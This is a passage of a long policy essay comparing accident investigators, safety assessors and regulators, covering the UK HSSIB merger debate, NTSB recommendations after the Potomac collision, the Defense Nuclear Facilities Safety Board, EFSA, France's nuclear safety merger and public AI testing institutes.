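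The clutter argument for abolishing HSSIB is weaker, because abolition would hardly have reduced the burden on hospital staff. Benneyworth told MPs that HSSIB's investigations had produced only 37 recommendations between its launch and the end of March 2026, all addressed to national organisations and none to individual hospitals. She also said that every other safety-critical industry separates the investigator from the regulator, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does both jobs.

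Hunt, who chairs a cross-party group of MPs and peers on patient safety, objected to the merger on legal grounds. He gave the example of a midwife who tells HSSIB in confidence about an omission that broke a regulation. If HSSIB were part of the CQC, the regulatory side might have a legal duty to use that information and might have to go to the High Court to get it from its own colleagues. An outside regulator can already ask the court for HSSIB's material, but after a merger the same organisation would argue both sides of the case.

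The CQC shared this concern. It warned MPs that it could end up opposing itself in court, Patient Safety Learning reported. In written evidence quoted in Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*, the CQC said it had not yet found an operational solution that would completely resolve the conflict. The CQC's concern is more persuasive than HSSIB's own objections because the CQC stood to gain powers and staff from the merger.

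Even complete legal protection might not have reassured the midwife. Benneyworth said HSSIB's investigators often hear people say, "We tell you this, but we wouldn't tell a regulatory body". She thought that even an email from a CQC address would change a conversation. She has an obvious interest in HSSIB's survival, and nobody has measured how many witnesses would have stayed silent. Still, if the safe space is meant to make people feel safe, their perception of it matters as much as the statute.

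HSSIB also investigates the CQC's performance. In a debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026), the Liberal Democrat MP Helen Morgan noted that the CQC had rated an NHS trust in Shropshire as good during a maternity scandal there. An investigator inside the CQC would have had to tell their employer that the rating was wrong. When an MP asked Dash what would happen if the CQC was the problem, she replied that "we then have to deal with that as a problem".

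### Safeguards, and the government's retreat

The bill would have carried the safe space over to the CQC. Its regulatory staff could not have seen protected material unless an exception in the statute applied. The CQC had well-documented failings, and ministers promised to wait until it had improved. The health minister Karin Smyth also pointed to restrictions on using reports in court and a statutory review of the new arrangements. Morgan's party proposed an oversight committee with most of its members from outside the CQC.

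These safeguards protected confidentiality better than independence. According to the Conservative health spokesperson Caroline Johnson, the government expected in its impact assessment that the health secretary would direct the topics of "the vast majority" of investigations. Ministers could already direct HSSIB but had seldom done so. The safe space would have been of little use where nobody asked the unit to investigate, and a unit busy with ministerial requests might have had little time to examine ministers' own decisions or the CQC's.

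The government dropped the merger in October 2026, as Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reported. On 22 October the Department of Health and Social Care updated its fact sheet to say that the bill would preserve HSSIB's current legal status. Four days later The Health Foundation published its *Briefing* (2026) for the bill's committee stage in the House of Lords. As of December 2026, HSSIB is still a separate body under the 2022 Act, and its safe space remains in force.

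## Recommendations that no one is bound to follow

The best argument for moving HSSIB into the CQC was that hospitals would find it harder to ignore their own regulator. Any investigator that can only advise is easier to ignore than a regulator. The NTSB tries to make up for this by publishing its recommendations, tracking what each recipient does and grading the result.

### From draft to closure

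Staff who specialise in recommendations help NTSB investigators turn findings into proposals that a recipient can carry out and the NTSB can check. The board members vote on the wording, usually when they adopt the accident report. If a danger needs action sooner, they can issue an urgent recommendation before the report, as they did six weeks after the Potomac collision.

Whether a recommendation requires a reply depends on who receives it. Under section 1135 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to reply in writing. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable for any action it agrees to take and reasons for any refusal. Companies, states and trade associations have no duty to reply.

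NTSB staff then assess the reply and draft a response for the board members to approve. While the recommendation is open, the board classifies the recipient's response so far as acceptable or unacceptable. The board closes the recommendation once the recipient has carried it out, has taken an acceptable alternative action, or has made clear that it will do neither.

One refusal in the NTSB's report for 2025 shows that the process can take years. In 2021 the board asked the FAA to make manufacturers of future airliners assess the safety of their antiskid brakes, including the risk that someone might cross the wires. The FAA was already working on a broader rule about safety assessments, and in March 2023 the NTSB warned that the draft would not satisfy the recommendation. The FAA replied that government guidance on private contacts during rulemaking prevented it from addressing the point by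 letter, so it would do so in the final rule. The final rule came out in August 2024 without resolving the NTSB's concerns, and in 2025 the board recorded the outcome as unacceptable.

### What the acceptance rate leaves out

The acceptance rate is the share of closed recommendations that the NTSB judges to have led to acceptable action. In 2025 the agency closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, which gives a rate of 90 per cent. The FAA's rate was 60 per cent.

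| Recipient | Closed, acceptable | Closed, unacceptable | Acceptance rate | Still open, response unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60% | 60 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 90% | 11 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 38 |
| Federal Transit Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 4 |
| Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration | 3 | 0 | 100% | 6 |
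| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 0 | 0 | – | 12 |
| Office of the Secretary of Transportation | 0 | 0 | – | 4 |
| All other recipients | 77 | 5 | 94% | Not reported |

These are small numbers for a single year, so the FAA's rate could easily look different in 2026. A bigger problem is that the rate covers only closed recommendations, so an agency that keeps putting off a decision can score better than one that openly refuses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, had a perfect acceptance rate on five closed recommendations, but the last column shows that it also had an unacceptable response to 62 open ones.

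The NTSB also grades the responses to its own recommendations, and recipients often disagree with the grades. In five of the six cases that the board closed against the FAA, the FAA said it had already dealt with the problem. In one of them, the board had asked the FAA to alert its inspectors to the dangers that an upheaval such as a merger or bankruptcy can create at an airline. The FAA pointed to a bulletin that had told staff about the accident. The NTSB replied that the bulletin predated the recommendation and did not stress the guidance inspectors were supposed to follow. The NTSB's argument seems stronger, but no outside body rules on such disputes. The NTSB has a reason to grade leniently, because that would make it look influential, and a reason to grade harshly, because that would put pressure on the FAA.

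A recommendation that is easy to carry out counts as much in the rate as one that calls for a rule requiring new equipment in thousands of aircraft. The pipeline regulator earned an acceptable grade for a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt formal safety management systems. So did the emergency management agency of Columbiana County, Ohio, which updated its plans after a freight train carrying hazardous materials derailed in East Palestine in 2023. The county agency has no power over local emergency services, so its new plan only recommends that incident commanders immediately receive any list of a train's cargo that the agency obtains.

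The rate also doesn't reflect how long recipients take to act. In 2012 the NTSB asked the Coast Guard to make its testing of civilian staff after accidents match the rules for commercial shipping. The Coast Guard introduced drug tests but not alcohol tests, and the board closed the recommendation as unacceptable 13 years later. Some older recommendations became rules after long delays, and these count as successes no matter how many accidents happened in the meantime.

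The rate understates the NTSB's influence in one respect, because companies often make changes during an investigation without waiting for a recommendation. The agency counted 356 such safety actions in 2025. For example, after a light rail vehicle hit the post at the end of the track in Norristown, Pennsylvania, the operator worked with investigators and cut the speed limit for approaching the last station on a line from 15 to 5 miles per hour.

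### The warnings before the Potomac collision

The Potomac collision of January 2025 followed two sets of unheeded warnings. The first came from controllers who had proposed moving or eliminating the helicopter route after a near miss in 2013. NTSB investigator Brian Soper told the board that the FAA had chosen not to do so, Claims Journal reported. The controllers' group lacked the NTSB's formal standing, so the FAA did not have to give it written reasons for refusing.

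The NTSB itself gave the other warning, about Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). ADS-B Out transmits an aircraft's position and speed, and ADS-B In receives these signals from other aircraft, so pilots can see nearby traffic on a display and get an alert if something comes too close. The FAA has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since 2020 but has never required ADS-B In. The NTSB asked the FAA to require it several times over two decades, including after a 2019 collision near Ketchikan, Alaska, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*.

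The NTSB (2026) simulated the last minute of the flight to find out whether the equipment would have helped over the Potomac. A suitable ADS-B system would have warned the jet's pilots of the helicopter 59 seconds before the collision, giving its direction and distance, and again at 35 seconds. Homendy told senators that the accident would not have happened if the jet had had ADS-B In. The simulation could not show what the pilots would have done, but her conclusion is plausible because they would have had almost a minute to react and known where to look.

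The equipment was only part of the explanation. The NTSB adopted 74 findings and 50 recommendations in January 2026, and has published more than 19,000 pages of evidence. Besides the helicopter route, the board blamed the workload in the airport's control tower, where one controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of instrument errors. The helicopter had faulty altitude data and was not transmitting ADS-B Out. The board also listed the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations on avoiding collisions as a contributing factor.

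The FAA acted much faster on some advice after the crash, removing the dangerous section of the helicopter route within three days of the NTSB's urgent recommendation. That change meant a new chart and some inconvenience for helicopter operators, whereas an ADS-B In requirement would cost thousands of aircraft owners money. The FAA also looked for similar dangers at other airports, but Homendy said in January 2026 that she was not satisfied with the work. Airlines had complained to her that nobody at the FAA was listening to their concerns about Burbank, California. The FAA responded that it had just lowered the altitude of traffic around a neighbouring airport to keep that traffic further from aircraft landing at Burbank.

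### ROTOR, ALERT and the deal in Congress

Congress can require safety measures that the NTSB can only recommend. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, sponsored by the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell. It would have required ADS-B In on every aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out, and would have repealed a provision that let military helicopters fly around Washington without transmitting their position.

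The bill then stalled in the House of Representatives. Sam Graves, the Republican chair of the committee responsible for aviation, objected that the equipment would burden private flying. Rick Larsen, its senior Democrat, suggested that the committee might seek changes. In February 2026 they and the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee introduced the ALERT Act, whose stated aim was to address all 50 recommendations.

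The NTSB refused to support the bill. In a letter of 26 February, the NTSB (2026) told the sponsors that the bill would address only a few of the recommendations and that many key provisions, including those on ADS-B In, fell short. All four board members and three senior officials signed the letter. Tim LeBaron, the head of the agency's aviation safety office, publicly accused unnamed people of trying to "water-down our evidence-based recommendations".

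The sponsors then met the agency over several weeks and rewrote the bill. According to the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026), the version posted on 24 March would require actions that, once completed, would address the NTSB's recommendations. The NTSB could not vote on the bill or veto it, but its public rejection of the earlier text made the bill hard to defend, because the bill was meant to carry out the NTSB's recommendations.

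The House passed the revised ALERT Act in April, which left each chamber with its own bill. Lawmakers went into their August recess without agreeing on a single version, Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*. By mid-November they had settled the ADS-B In requirement but were still negotiating over military aircraft, according to Walsh (2026) in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*.

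Four committees finally agreed on a text, under the ROTOR name, on 7 December 2026. Daleo (2026), in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) describe its main provisions:

- Aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out, including military ones, would need ADS-B In by the end of 2031.
- Larger aircraft would need built-in systems with visual and audible alerts, while some others could use portable devices.
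- The military could no longer use an exemption for sensitive missions to avoid transmitting on routine or training flights.
- The FAA would have to review helicopter routes around the country and set up an office to coordinate with the Department of Defense.
- An expert panel would evaluate how the FAA manages safety across the agency.

The package was still not law on 8 December, according to EconoTimes' *Congressional Package Would Require ADS-B In by Dec. 31, 2031* (2026). Daleo counted 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations as still open, more than ten months after the board adopted them. Some may be open only because the work takes time, not because recipients have refused them. Even if the package passes, its deadline for ADS-B In will fall almost seven years after the collision.

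### Should recommendations be binding?

If the FAA had had to follow the NTSB's early advice on ADS-B In, the regional jet would probably have carried it in January 2025 and, according to Homendy, 67 people would still be alive. This is the best argument for binding recommendations. The FAA's record also supports it, since at the end of 2025 the NTSB considered the agency's responses to 60 open recommendations unacceptable.

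The timing weakens the example a little. The deal in Congress gives aircraft owners about five years to comply. On that schedule, even an order issued in 2019, the year of the Ketchikan collision, would not have taken effect until 2024, and the NTSB needed time to investigate that accident first. To be sure of protecting the jet, an order would have had to follow one of the earlier recommendations. Making NTSB recommendations binding would also not have helped the controllers who wanted to move the helicopter route, because their advice did not come from the NTSB.

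One objection is that somebody has to weigh safety against cost and feasibility. At the Senate hearing, Homendy answered complaints about the price of ADS-B In by pointing out that a portable receiver can cost as little as $400. American Airlines had fitted it to 298 of its Airbus A321s, and retrofitting costs around $50,000 per aircraft, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. At that price, equipping all 298 would cost about $15 million, which is modest for a large airline. Homendy may well be right that the equipment is worth the money.

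She also called human life "priceless", which is reasonable for an accident investigator to say but does not help a regulator choose between safety measures. The FAA has limited staff to write rules, and airlines cannot spend the same money on two improvements. Investigators examine accidents that have happened, so they see the benefits of prevention more clearly than its costs to everyone else.

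The people who would bear those costs also deserve a hearing. The FAA normally takes public comments on a proposed rule, which would be pointless if an NTSB recommendation had already settled the matter. The parties to an investigation can suggest changes to a recommendation, but the owner of a small private plane would not normally be a party to an airliner crash investigation. Those owners did have a voice in Congress, and the December deal would let some aircraft use portable devices.

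Another objection is that the investigator would eventually have to judge its own orders. Suppose the NTSB had required a particular warning system, and a false alarm from it later distracted a crew and contributed to a crash. The agency would have to decide whether its order was one of the causes. The Civil Aeronautics Board had this conflict from 1940, when President Franklin Roosevelt's reorganisation put it in charge of both safety rules and accident investigation, until Congress separated the two jobs in 1958.

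Binding powers would also give witnesses the same reason to hesitate with the NTSB that they have with a regulator. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, an agency that makes binding rules has almost no hope of protecting its members from dismissal. Many recommendations also could not sensibly become orders. After a gas explosion killed seven workers at a Pennsylvania chocolate factory in 2023, the NTSB addressed recommendations to trade associations and all 50 states, among others, and the Constitution does not let a federal agency order states to regulate.

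These objections rule out letting the investigator issue orders, but they do not justify letting a regulator delay a decision for 20 years. Congress could leave the decision with the regulator but require the regulator to decide by a fixed date and defend the result. The 90-day rule partly does this by requiring the Transportation Secretary to give reasons for refusing a recommendation and a timetable for any the department accepts. But there is no penalty for missing the timetable, and the recommendation can stay open.

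### A duty to answer: the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Congress set up a stricter version of this duty for nuclear weapons plants. The Department of Energy owns the sites where contractors build, maintain and dismantle American warheads and store the waste, and it regulates nuclear safety there. In 1988, after revelations of dangerous conditions at these sites, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to advise the Secretary of Energy. The board is meant to have five members, all experts in nuclear safety, and The Spokesman-Review reported that it had a staff of about 110. It can investigate accidents, and it also examines designs and working practices before an accident happens.

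It cannot give the department orders. Its recommendations instead go through a procedure laid down in the U.S. Code (2023) and summarised in the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *About Board Recommendations*:

1. Before recommending a measure, the board must consider whether it is technically and economically feasible.
2. The board publishes the recommendation and gives the public 30 days to comment.
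3. The Secretary has 45 days from publication to accept or reject it in writing, in whole or in part.
4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board may revise the recommendation or stand by it. The Secretary then makes a final decision, publishes the reasons and reports them to Congress.
5. The department has 90 days after the final decision to send the board a plan for whatever the Secretary accepted, and a year to carry out the plan. If it needs longer, it must explain the delay to Congress.

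This arrangement meets the main objections to binding recommendations. The board has to consider cost, the Secretary keeps the final decision, and the board never has to judge rules it has imposed. It also deals with a weakness in the NTSB's procedure, because the department must explain itself to Congress if it accepts a recommendation but leaves it unimplemented.

Accepted recommendations have taken years to carry out, well beyond the one-year timetable in the law. According to the Department of Energy (2026), in January 2025 the board closed a 2019 recommendation about the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. A 2020 recommendation on the department's nuclear safety rules led to a plan with 17 milestones. The department had completed 11 by autumn 2024 and has since reported delays to three others.

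The department rejected outright another 2019 recommendation, about the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where an accident could expose workers to tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads. In 2023 the board told the department to report every year on safety improvements there. The department had to answer the recommendation but did not have to accept it. Its answer put the disagreement on record and gave the board something to follow up.

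### A board with one member

The procedure has since largely stopped working because the board cannot start it. The board needs a quorum of three members to make formal decisions, and it lost its third when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general, who also oversees the board, warned that the lack of a quorum prevented it from using its full authority. The inspector general's 2025 report, *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges*, adds that the board had not had all five members since before the pandemic and that the Senate had received no nominations as of November 2025.

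By then Patricia Lee was the board's only member, because Thomas Summers had finished a second term in October (Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025)). The campaign site nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) blames administrations of both parties for leaving seats empty. The main consequence, it adds, is that the board cannot issue formal recommendations. The Secretary therefore has no new ones to accept or reject.

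Lee and the staff can still inspect sites, write letters and ask for reports. In October 2025, for example, the board sent the department the results of an investigation into workers' allegations about parts that keep nuclear explosives safe at Pantex. The investigation identified 19 opportunities for improvement, and the board asked for a response by April 2026, but none came. In a letter to the Secretary in April, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported that some department officials were citing the missing quorum as a reason not to answer its requests. The board replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum.

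The department has also restricted what the board can see. By law the Secretary must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary, and may refuse only people who lack a security clearance or do not need the access for their work. In March 2026, two senior officials claimed in a memorandum that the Secretary could also refuse access after deciding that a matter was outside the board's jurisdiction. If that were right, the department could decide which of its own activities the board could examine.

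In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that its problems with access were the most significant in its history. The Department of Energy had explicitly refused eight requests in six months. One was for the technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from nuclear safety requirements at two Pantex facilities. Officials said the reviews were for internal use only. The department also stopped supporting a review of the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives, where a stray current could be extremely dangerous, so the board had to abandon that review.

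The department describes the relationship differently. It reported to Congress in May 2026 that, in the year to September 2025, it had given the board more than 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests and had taken part in 12 meetings or briefings. But the board says a growing number of its staff's requests have gone unfulfilled since October 2025, so those figures do little to rebut its complaint.

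The dispute was continuing on 23 November 2026, when Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board still lacked full access to the department's nuclear site in Nevada. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) said the White House had still not nominated enough board members, while the department was trying to increase weapons production and appeared to be weakening its safety rules. The association campaigns against nuclear weapons, but the board's letters support its account of the denied access and the revision of safety rules.

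After an earlier dispute over access, Congress directed the board and the department in 2021 to negotiate a written agreement on working together, which they signed the following year. The board says that many of the current restrictions are inconsistent with that agreement. The law gives the board no way to penalise the department for missing a deadline or withholding a document, so it can only report the problem to Congress again. Lee's term ends in October 2027, and unless the Senate confirms someone else by then, the board could have no members.

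## Independent assessors who advise before an accident

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board does much of its work before anything goes wrong. For example, its staff examine the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives to try to foresee an accident. In this work the board is an assessor, a body that judges the safety of a plant, product or system before harm occurs and advises whoever makes the decisions.

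An investigator can examine physical evidence, such as Flight 1282's door plug, but an assessor has to predict from designs, tests and experience with similar products. The assessor's predictions are easy to dispute and hard to check, even years later. If a regulator closes a reactor on an assessor's advice, nobody will learn whether it would have had an accident. If the regulator ignores the advice and nothing happens, the assessor may still have been right that the risk was too high.

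Assessors also have a different audience from accident investigators. The NTSB addresses recommendations to many agencies, companies and states, usually after an accident that the public already knows about. An assessor often answers a question from a single decision-maker who wants to license something by a certain date. If the advice stays private, outsiders may never learn that the decision-maker overruled it.

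The conflict-of-interest argument for separation is weaker for assessors than for investigators, because an investigator may have to blame the regulator, while an assessor mostly judges somebody else's product. With assessors, the main danger is that a regulator's own scientists will feel pressure to give answers that support a decision the regulator already wants to make.

### The Red Book

By the early 1980s, critics were challenging the science behind US decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and many other substances. Congress asked for a study of how agencies assess the risks of such substances, which the National Research Council published in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually called the Red Book. An industry group and a bill in the House of Representatives had both proposed moving risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies.

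*Recommendations*, the final chapter of the National Academies' book, urges agencies to keep risk assessment and risk management clearly apart in their thinking. Risk assessment means describing, as accurately as the science allows, what a substance may do to people's health. Risk management means weighing those effects against the costs and other consequences of regulating, and deciding what to do. If people suspect that the cost of a ban has influenced how an agency reads a cancer study, they will distrust both the study and the ban.

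But the committee advised against putting the tasks in separate organisations. It had surveyed the agencies and found no clear evidence that policy influenced the science less where the two staffs were more separate. It also thought that assessors and decision-makers need to talk to each other. Assessors have to know which options are under consideration to estimate people's exposure under each, and new options often emerge during the assessment. Decision-makers need to hear how weak the evidence is and how far the answer depends on assumptions. A separate body might also deliver its work late or in a form the regulator can't use.

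Above all, the committee thought the real problem was a shortage of data on the hazards themselves, which no reorganisation would fix.

The committee's alternative was to require agencies to submit a written assessment to independent scientists, none of them agency employees, before an important decision. The scientists' critique would be public but not binding, and the agency would discuss any important criticism when it proposed a rule. This is a small version of the two-headed model, with the outside scientists reviewing the assessment instead of producing it. One weakness is that the head of the agency would appoint the reviewers, although the committee wanted the public and scientific organisations to nominate candidates.

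In the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), ten years later, committee member D. Warner North was still arguing for better procedures rather than new institutions. The argument about missing data is still convincing. The survey is less persuasive, because influence of this kind is hard to detect from outside and the committee called its own judgements "necessarily subjective".

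### The European Food Safety Authority

The European Union took the other side after the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, but in March 1996 they announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it. Britain's agriculture ministry had been responsible for both the prosperity of farming and food safety. In 1997 an inquiry by the European Parliament accused the European Commission, too, of putting the beef market ahead of public health.

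In 2002 the EU set up the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) under Regulation (EC) No 178/2002. EFSA's scientific panels assess risks and publish opinions. The Commission and the member governments decide what to do. They must take EFSA's opinion into account but may also weigh other matters, such as economic effects and whether a rule can be enforced.

Supporters of this arrangement argue that officials who want a convenient answer cannot pressure scientists who work for someone else, and that publishing the advice lets consumers see when politicians depart from it. The Commission did not let EFSA make the decisions, partly because trading off health against cost is a political choice and voters cannot remove a panel of toxicologists.

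BSE is imperfect evidence for separating assessors from regulators, because the worst conflict in Britain was between protecting consumers and promoting an industry. Taking promotion away from the ministry would have resolved much of that conflict.

EFSA's later work also supports the Red Book's view that assessment is never free of policy. In 2021 EFSA concluded that titanium dioxide, a white colouring, was no longer safe as a food additive, because it could not rule out damage to DNA and so could not set a safe daily intake. The EU banned the additive the next year. British food safety officials reviewed the evidence, disagreed with EFSA and allowed the additive to stay on sale in Great Britain. The two sides differed largely over how much doubt should count against a product, which is partly a policy question even when a separate organisation does the assessment.

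### France: an expert institute and a regulator

France had an arrangement like EFSA's for nuclear safety for almost twenty years and then abandoned it. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission du développement durable* (Fugit and Armand, 2024), a parliamentary report on the bill that ended the arrangement, gives its history. Safety advice originally came from the atomic energy commission (CEA), which ran its own nuclear installations. Reformers spent decades trying to make that advice more independent of the CEA. In 2002 the government created a separate expert body, the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN). In 2006 Parliament made the regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), independent of ministers.

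At the time, ASN made the decisions about civil reactors, and IRSN supplied most of the technical analysis behind them. The two were never fully separate, since ASN's president sat on IRSN's board and ASN gave opinions on the institute's research programmes. Fugit and Armand describe a continuum between expertise and decision, and reject the idea that one body served as a check on the other.

The government's case for merging them began with workload. In February 2022 President Macron announced a programme of new reactors. Operators also wanted to run old ones beyond 50 or 60 years, and start-ups were designing small reactors of many kinds. The government expected one organisation to handle all this better than two, for several reasons:

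- ASN and IRSN worked under an agreement renewed every five years, nine supporting documents and a protocol negotiated every year. A single management could simply set priorities.
- Each had its own emergency centre, so the authorities would hear from two bodies in a crisis.
- Both were competing for the same scarce specialists.

The rapporteurs themselves said that the old system had worked satisfactorily since 2006 and that the two bodies had largely overcome their early problems coordinating. The case for the merger therefore rested more on a prediction about future workload than on a past failure. Foreign practice did not settle whether to merge them. The United States, Canada and Japan combine expertise and decision-making in one body, Belgium separates them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends neither model.

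The CGT, a trade union confederation, made the opponents' main argument in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN*. It said that whoever assesses a risk before a decision should not be controlled by the person who has to make the decision and live with its constraints. A separate expert can also argue directly with the operator and the public, which the union thought improved both the analysis and people's trust in it. The union was also defending jobs and employment terms, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

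Another objection concerned publication. The association of local committees that monitor nuclear sites, ANCCLI (2024), complained that the bill left transparency to internal rules, which the new authority could change in private. An undated text on a site of Force Ouvrière, another union confederation, argues instead that IRSN had been too open and interfered with ASN's decisions by publishing analyses that ASN had requested. Publication does have a real drawback, because a regulator will find it harder to overrule advice that everyone has read, but that constraint is also much of the reason for having a separate expert.

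The National Assembly had already rejected the merger in 2023. In March 2024 its sustainable development committee removed the article creating the merged body. The full Assembly restored the article and passed the bill by a single vote.

### What the merger has changed so far

The Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR) opened on 1 January 2025. According to a record of the Assemblée nationale, about 1,600 staff joined from the expert institute IRSN and 500 from ASN, so most of the new regulator's employees came from the institute.

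ASNR has tried to keep the two tasks separate within one organisation, roughly as the Red Book recommended. Under ASNR's *Décision n° 2026-DC-051* (2026), adopted in July, a technical director validates expert assessments, while deputy directors general and a chief inspector validate inspections and decisions. All of them support the same director general. Lower down, experts and regulators often share a manager. The service for the transport of radioactive materials, for example, has one bureau that oversees transport and another that assesses its safety. Sharing a manager should help experts and regulators talk to each other, but it should also make it harder for an expert to keep disagreeing with a colleague who has a deadline.

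ASNR has also defined how it will publish expert opinions, and it has set up an ethics committee. One of the committee's concerns is staff who move between ASNR and the companies it oversees. ASNR wants to encourage these moves because specialists are scarce, but the moves also create a risk of regulatory capture.

Money has become a problem sooner than the merger's supporters suggested. In *Avis n° 2026-AV-026* (2026), ASNR objects to a cut of about €30 million in its yearly operating budget of €135 million. It says much of the cut is falling on its core work, especially research, and it wants back six research posts lost in the merger. The government might have cut two separate bodies just as hard, so the merger is not clearly to blame. But research used to have an institute to defend it, and now it competes with inspections for the same money.

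In October 2026, ASNR invited bids from independent firms to review the environmental impact study for two new reactors at Gravelines, as La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026) reported. The merger that created ASNR was meant to pool expertise, so seeking outside reviewers is a little awkward, but a single contract does not prove that ASNR lacks expertise.

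Relations with the local committees have survived. In June 2026 the committees joined ASNR in a statement that praised the 2006 law on nuclear transparency and reaffirmed their commitment to it (ASNR, HCTISN and ANCCLI, *20 ans de la loi relative à la transparence*, 2026).

ASNR describes itself as fully operational. Regulators from other countries are due to review its work in 2027, which should give a more detached view, but they too may struggle to tell whether expert advice has become more cautious. When ASN and IRSN disagreed, the dispute was between two institutions with their own leaders and reputations. ASNR can settle the same kind of dispute in an internal meeting, and outsiders will know that the experts were overruled only if the published opinions show it.

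### AI's public assessors

Governments began setting up assessors for AI in 2023, before most of them had any regulator for the most capable models. The British and American assessors test models themselves. The EU has given a panel of scientists the right to issue alerts.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers created it inside a government department | The Commerce Department created it, without a statute | The EU's AI Act |
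| Access to models | Companies agree to it | Companies agree to it | Through the Commission, which can compel access |
| Who must listen | Nobody | Nobody | The AI Office receives its alerts but may choose not to act |
| If nobody acts | It can publish or advise ministers | It can publish or advise other agencies | It can issue another alert |

The British institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In 2024 ministers promised a law that would make the institute more independent and make the companies' voluntary commitments binding, but they introduced no such bill in 2024 or 2025.

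CAISI was also called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the institute in its first year, described its beginnings in a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025). Congress had neither authorised nor funded the institute, so it ran on money left over in the Commerce Department's budget, and Stanford paid Reich's salary. The institute gave policymakers information but made no rules.

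Reich thought companies had good reasons to let it test their models. They could say that someone outside the company had checked the models, which might help them in court if one later caused a disaster. He worried that the public would therefore mistake the tests for a safety certificate, even though they covered only a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The two institutes' joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 shows how little force such findings have. The institutes had access to the model before its release in October, but published their report about four weeks after it. They found that known techniques could get around the safeguards they tested in most cases. Other companies' models had similar weaknesses, and the institutes did not ask Anthropic to withdraw this one. If they had wanted to stop the release, they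 could only have tried to persuade Anthropic.

A private warning can still lead a company to fix a fault before release, to avoid embarrassment or harm. But a company that dislikes the results can offer less access next time, as OpenAI could have done by declining to invite METR back. An assessor that depends on invitations also can't insist on testing the model that worries it most.

The EU's scientific panel can have up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. Under the AI Act, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for stricter regulation as a model with systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and reasons behind it.

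The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model (including through its source code), and eventually restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It can appoint members of the panel to help with the evaluation. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers. The panel can ask the Commission to obtain information from a company, but cannot demand it directly.

Of these arrangements, the European one is closest to the two-headed model, because an independent assessor advises a regulator that can act. Its weakness is that the AI Act allows the Commission to use its powers after an alert but does not require it to. The Commission also does not have to tell the public why it did nothing, whereas the US Secretary of Energy must give public reasons for rejecting a recommendation on nuclear weapons plants. Britain and the United States have testers, but neither has a regulator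 with comparable powers over frontier models to act on the results.

### The Great American AI Act and private verifiers

A bipartisan draft in the US House, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would fill part of this gap. It would establish CAISI in law, give it $100 million a year for three years and let it charge fees. That law would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term. CAISI would be more secure than it is now but would have little protection from a hostile administration.

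CAISI's own assessments would still rely on public information, audit reports, and whatever companies chose to share. It would need a company's consent to publish what that company shared, and no government could use the information to regulate the activity it concerned. These limits have much the same aim as protected testimony, but if a company voluntarily showed CAISI evidence of a serious danger, the government might be unable to use that evidence to make the company deal with it.

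The stronger powers would go to private organisations. Developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by CAISI, which would work as follows:

1. The verifier gets timely access to the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The developer may impose security limits, but the report must describe any that matter.
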